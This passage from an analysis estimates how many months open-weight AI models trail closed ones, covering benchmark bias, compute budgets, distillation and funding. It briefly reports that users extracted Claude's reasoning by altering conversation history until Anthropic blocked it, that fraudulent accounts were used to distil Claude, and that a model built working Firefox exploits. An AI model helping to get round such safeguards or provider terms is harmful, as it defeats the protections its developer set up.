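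For example, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 130 days after that model's release, but OpenAI had released the full o1 by then. The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. SemiAnalysis judged the agentic era partly on coding, where open models have gained more ground than in most other subjects.

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found the same split between coding and other subjects. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found it had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The average lag had stayed just under five months throughout,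 so Dborin warned in June that the December date might be wrong.

The straight-line projection was wrong, although open models came closer than the flat average would suggest. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's closed Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index. But other closed models scored higher, and in early December Kimi trailed the leaders on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The projection failed because it assumed that the last months of a lag are as easy to remove as the first.

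### What the estimates miss

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka and Epoch both point out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That would make the true gap between developers larger. Open developers hold models back too, though Moonshot did so only briefly. It unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Measured to the unveiling, the lag would have been 52 days.

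A more serious problem is that developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are wholly or mostly private. It measured how long open models took to pass each score after a closed model first did, typically at 5% steps. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

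Amazon's results for Ergo show an even sharper contrast between public and private tests. Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public software-engineering test. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Amazon sells a competitor to Kimi, and its private tasks may suit Ergo, which scored 65.4%. But that would not explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did so much better than both Kimi and Ergo.

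Some errors make open models look further behind than they are. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can slightly reduce the models' performance. OpenAI had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, one of the private tests in the LessWrong analysis, which may have raised its models' scores. The UK institute did not tune its set-up for the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

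The choice of test can even change which model ranks higher. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. Its score was higher than those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored below both on ExploitBench, where a model must develop working attacks. Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Mistral reported 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon's run of the same model and test gave 30.1%.

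Together, the biases probably make the shortest estimates of the lag too short. The errors that make open models look worse seem too small to explain why the lag is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. For work that doesn't resemble a public benchmark, six months or more is a better guess than three.

### What a few months mean for a user

The lag matters most for long, difficult jobs, such as when a company wants to hand over a whole project. On Amazon's set of very long software tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 13.1% of the time and Ergo 20.5%, compared with 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

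Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR to express the lag in hours of work. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, and Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, an open one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

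Mozilla oversimplified when it concluded that either an open or a closed model would do for tasks under eight hours. A model that completes half of its longest tasks will still fail at some shorter ones, and the stronger model will fail less often. A user who checks the work can tolerate these failures more easily than one who lets the model work unsupervised.

Security teams have another reason to want the best model. The UK institute describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. But a model can be dangerous well before it reaches the frontier. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

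For a fixed job, such as sorting customer messages, the lag matters only until an open model is good enough, and that model may be much cheaper to run. The UK institute estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time.

For many users, cost and maintenance are bigger obstacles than the lag. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% listed the cost of infrastructure or computing among their challenges, 24% listed maintenance, and 17% listed inadequate model performance. Users who want to avoid renting hardware altogether have to accept less capable models. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

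## Whether the cost of scale will widen the gap

Open developers have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets than the companies they follow. A developer with a smaller budget should stay about the same distance behind if its computing power grows as fast as the leader's, and should fall further behind only if it grows more slowly. That may now happen to the Chinese developers that make the best open models, because American closed developers are raising their spending very quickly and the US government is restricting access to chips.

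### What a frontier model costs

Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, so high sales help a developer afford a larger training run next time. A closed developer earns money whenever a paying customer uses its model. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model if the licence allows it, so much of the money from its use goes to companies other than its developer.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold. Costs rise more slowly largely because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's estimates to track the most expensive known training run. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That means the cost only doubled each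 year, but the estimates cover a subset of models and may miss the most expensive ones. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The final run is only part of the bill. Laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI has also broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Z.ai:

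| Company | Period | Revenue | Computing to serve users | Computing for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| MiniMax | January to September | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million |
| Z.ai | January to June | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million |

After paying for the computing that served its users, Anthropic had enough revenue left to cover 44% of its research computing. MiniMax and Z.ai could each cover about 10%. At its half-year rate, Z.ai would have spent about one-eleventh as much as Anthropic on research computing over the whole year. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, so they are less certain than those for the other two companies.

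Anthropic has since grown much larger. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Closed developers rely on outside money as well as sales. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic burn more than $30 billion a year between them, but lenders will advance them money against future sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's building programme, and Anthropic's partners and lenders arranged much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Mistral's 3-billion-euro funding round would pay for roughly one month of Anthropic's computing.

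Among companies that publish weights, only Meta can spend on the same scale as the leading developers of closed models. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre known today. But Meta keeps its strongest models closed, so this spending helps open models only after a delay.

### A simple model of the lag

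A short calculation can show how a difference in compute turns into a lag. It is an illustration and leaves out a great deal.

Suppose that the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year. Suppose also that better algorithms and data make every developer k times more efficient each year, so that the same ability takes k times less compute. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows by a factor of g × k a year. A follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute, and f stays constant. To reach the leader's present level, the follower's effective compute must grow by a factor of 1/f. If this takes L years, then (g × k)^L = 1/f, and therefore:

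L = ln(1/f) / ln(g × k)

With g = 4 and k = 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 11 months behind, and one with a third is about 5 months behind. A k of 3 fits older research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Epoch's current figure for g is 5. For k, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide because developers seldom disclose their training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. With g = 5, the lag in months is:

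| Follower's compute | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| A tenth | 12.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| A hundredth | 24.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

The lag depends on the follower's budget as a share of the leader's, not on the difference in dollars. If the leader's budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while the follower's grows from $100 million to $1 billion, the difference grows tenfold but the lag stays the same. If the share falls, the lag grows, but slowly. With k = 10, each halving of the share adds about two months.

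A follower's training compute, as a share of the leader's, could plausibly halve every year for a while. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a follower's training compute grew only that fast while the leader's grew fivefold, the follower would fall two months further behind each year. But the leaders can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once they use a much larger part of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the total grows. The lag would then level off again, though it would be longer than before.

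The model probably understates small developers' disadvantage in one respect, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger.

Under the model, Mensch's forecast that Mistral will catch up within months also looks hard to meet. If Mistral trains with about a hundredth of the leaders' compute, as the size of its cluster suggests, the best estimate of its lag is 14 months.

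### Why the measured lag is shorter

Epoch measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, while the model predicts seven for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. With k = 10, a four-month lag corresponds to 27% of the leader's compute, so a follower with only a tenth would have to get 2.7 times as much out of each chip as the leader does. If the lag of eight to ten months found on private tests is more accurate, the follower has no such efficiency advantage.

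Open developers may have more than a tenth of the computing power that closed developers have. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74% and the Chinese share at 14%. If training runs followed that ratio, open models would lag closed ones by about five months. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad.

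Published methods help too. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot release papers and weights that the others can build on, as TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026) describes. Even a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-folding system within seven months. But closed developers also benefit from open publication, since they read the same papers and can download the same weights. And even a follower that fully understands a new method needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

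Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, and others have moved the other way. Epoch found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Repeating a known result also takes less compute than achieving it first, because a follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level might fall 60-fold each year. With 60 in place of k, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is just under five months behind. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, so it shows only that the smaller amount of compute needed to repeat a result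 could account for most of the difference.

### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer first collects a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers along with any reasoning shown. It can then filter out bad answers, for example by running the code. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the good answers token by token. Learning from finished solutions takes much less computation than finding them by trial and error.

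Distillation can require only a modest amount of text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a small student loses much of the teacher's ability.

Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage. That is consistent with the 2.7-fold advantage calculated above, although both figures are rough. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than in general use. Distillation may therefore be one reason open models look weaker on private tests.

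There is good evidence that Chinese developers use the technique, but less about how much they depend on it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three. It calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but complains that these customers broke its terms and regional restrictions. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

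A delay at Z.ai is a better test of dependence, because it shows what happened when distillation became harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, citing a single anonymous source. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If so, the pressure may be pushing Z.ai to find its own ways to make models more efficient.

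American companies have built most of the barriers to distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The Trump administration has promised a crackdown, but by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-model developer on its export blacklist over distillation.

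The government has acted more firmly on chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Its lag grows by a day each day between releases, so six extra months would add about three months to its average lag. The effect on open models as a group would be smaller if other developers released strong models in between.

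Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on distillation. In Meta's August essay he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that all AI models derive from human knowledge. He also said that America could not lead in open models if it imposed such restrictions. The principle is a reasonable defence of learning from honestly obtained outputs, but it doesn't justify using fraudulent accounts to get them. Meta once took the opposite view, when its Llama 2 licence forbade using Llama to train other language models.

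Zuckerberg also wants to keep export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories. He would let Americans download Chinese models while making it harder for Chinese developers to train them. If the controls work and American companies don't take those developers' place, the best open models will fall further behind closed ones.

Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is a poor way to take the lead. A student model can come close to its teacher and may surpass it in some areas with further training. However, someone has to build the stronger teacher first, and no policy can remove that limit.

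### Who pays for open models

Meta pays for its open models mainly with advertising revenue. That funding would stop if shareholders lost patience or if Meta decided it could earn more by keeping the weights private. Shareholders' patience may already be strained. In June, Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

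Mistral's income comes from customers who want control over their AI and from European buyers who don't want to depend on America. A closed developer could compete for these customers by letting them run its models on their own machines. Another European company could also offer them a stronger Chinese model on European hardware. Mistral is protected from that second kind of competitor by distrust of Chinese models, which it encourages. Stock told Nolan that someone could alter a model's behaviour so that it leaked a company's secrets.

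Cloud companies and chip makers profit when customers need hardware to run open models. This gives Amazon a reason to publish a model like Ergo, but Amazon also receives a share of Anthropic's revenue, so it can do well without open models. Chip makers need open models even less when closed developers will buy every chip the chip makers can produce. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba has compromised since 2024 by publishing most of its models and keeping the best ones closed.

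The Chinese start-ups rely heavily on investors. *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) reports that Z.ai gets 85% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own machines, while MiniMax gets 71% from consumer apps. Epoch's figures also show a loss of over $10 per dollar of revenue for Z.ai, but only about $5 for MiniMax, because they exclude paper changes in the value of MiniMax's liabilities. Both companies need outside money for every new model, and investors can change their minds quickly. Fortune (2026) described a listed Chinese developer with $106 million in annual revenue whose market value at times passed $127 billion. Its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

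The Chinese state can support developers for reasons other than profit, and AI has a prominent place in its latest five-year plan. But that support need not go to open models. If the government came to see published weights as a security risk, or as a help to foreign competitors, it could tell its companies to stop publishing them.

Open models also threaten closed developers' income. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the closed laboratories' profit margins. Closed developers would then have less to spend on the next training run, which would slow progress at the frontier and shorten open models' lag. Cloutier and colleagues think the danger is smaller than it first appears, and Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 supports that view so far.

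### Running costs and faster research

Even if open developers can keep paying for training, their users still need expensive hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 below. Developers also got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

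Most customers can rent hardware or pay a hosting company instead of buying their own. Several hosts can offer the same open model, and competition between them holds down the price. But prices can also rise, as in August 2026, when DeepSeek more than doubled what it charged for its model's output. High running costs limit who can use an open model, but they don't make the model less capable.

Closed developers' use of their own models for research is a greater threat to catching up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed some 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Globaia's summary. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other laboratories' models. For now,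 AI mostly assists human researchers and can't make the most important advances alone.

The effect on the lag depends on who benefits. If every developer progressed twice as fast, followers would reach the leader's current level in half the time, and a seven-month lag would shrink to three and a half months. If only the leader doubled its pace, followers would need two months to match each month of its progress, and the lag would grow by six months a year. At METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would grow by about three and a half months a year.

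Followers should get part of the benefit, because they can do research with open models that are a few months old, and some can pay for closed ones. But a closed developer can use its strongest model internally before anyone else has access, and has more chips to run it on. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November suggests this advantage had not yet created a large gap between released models.

Once AI systems can improve themselves, Zuckerberg wrote, any laboratory that doesn't give its system a substantial amount of computing for this purpose "will inherently fall behind". He suggested that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. In the model above, a 100-fold gain that the leader kept to itself would add 14 months to everyone else's lag.

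He proposes that Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to compete in self-improvement while leaving most of it for people's own goals. Mistral and the Chinese start-ups can't build on that scale with their present income. They would have to copy the discoveries of richer laboratories, and they could keep up only if those discoveries leaked as quickly as earlier ones have.
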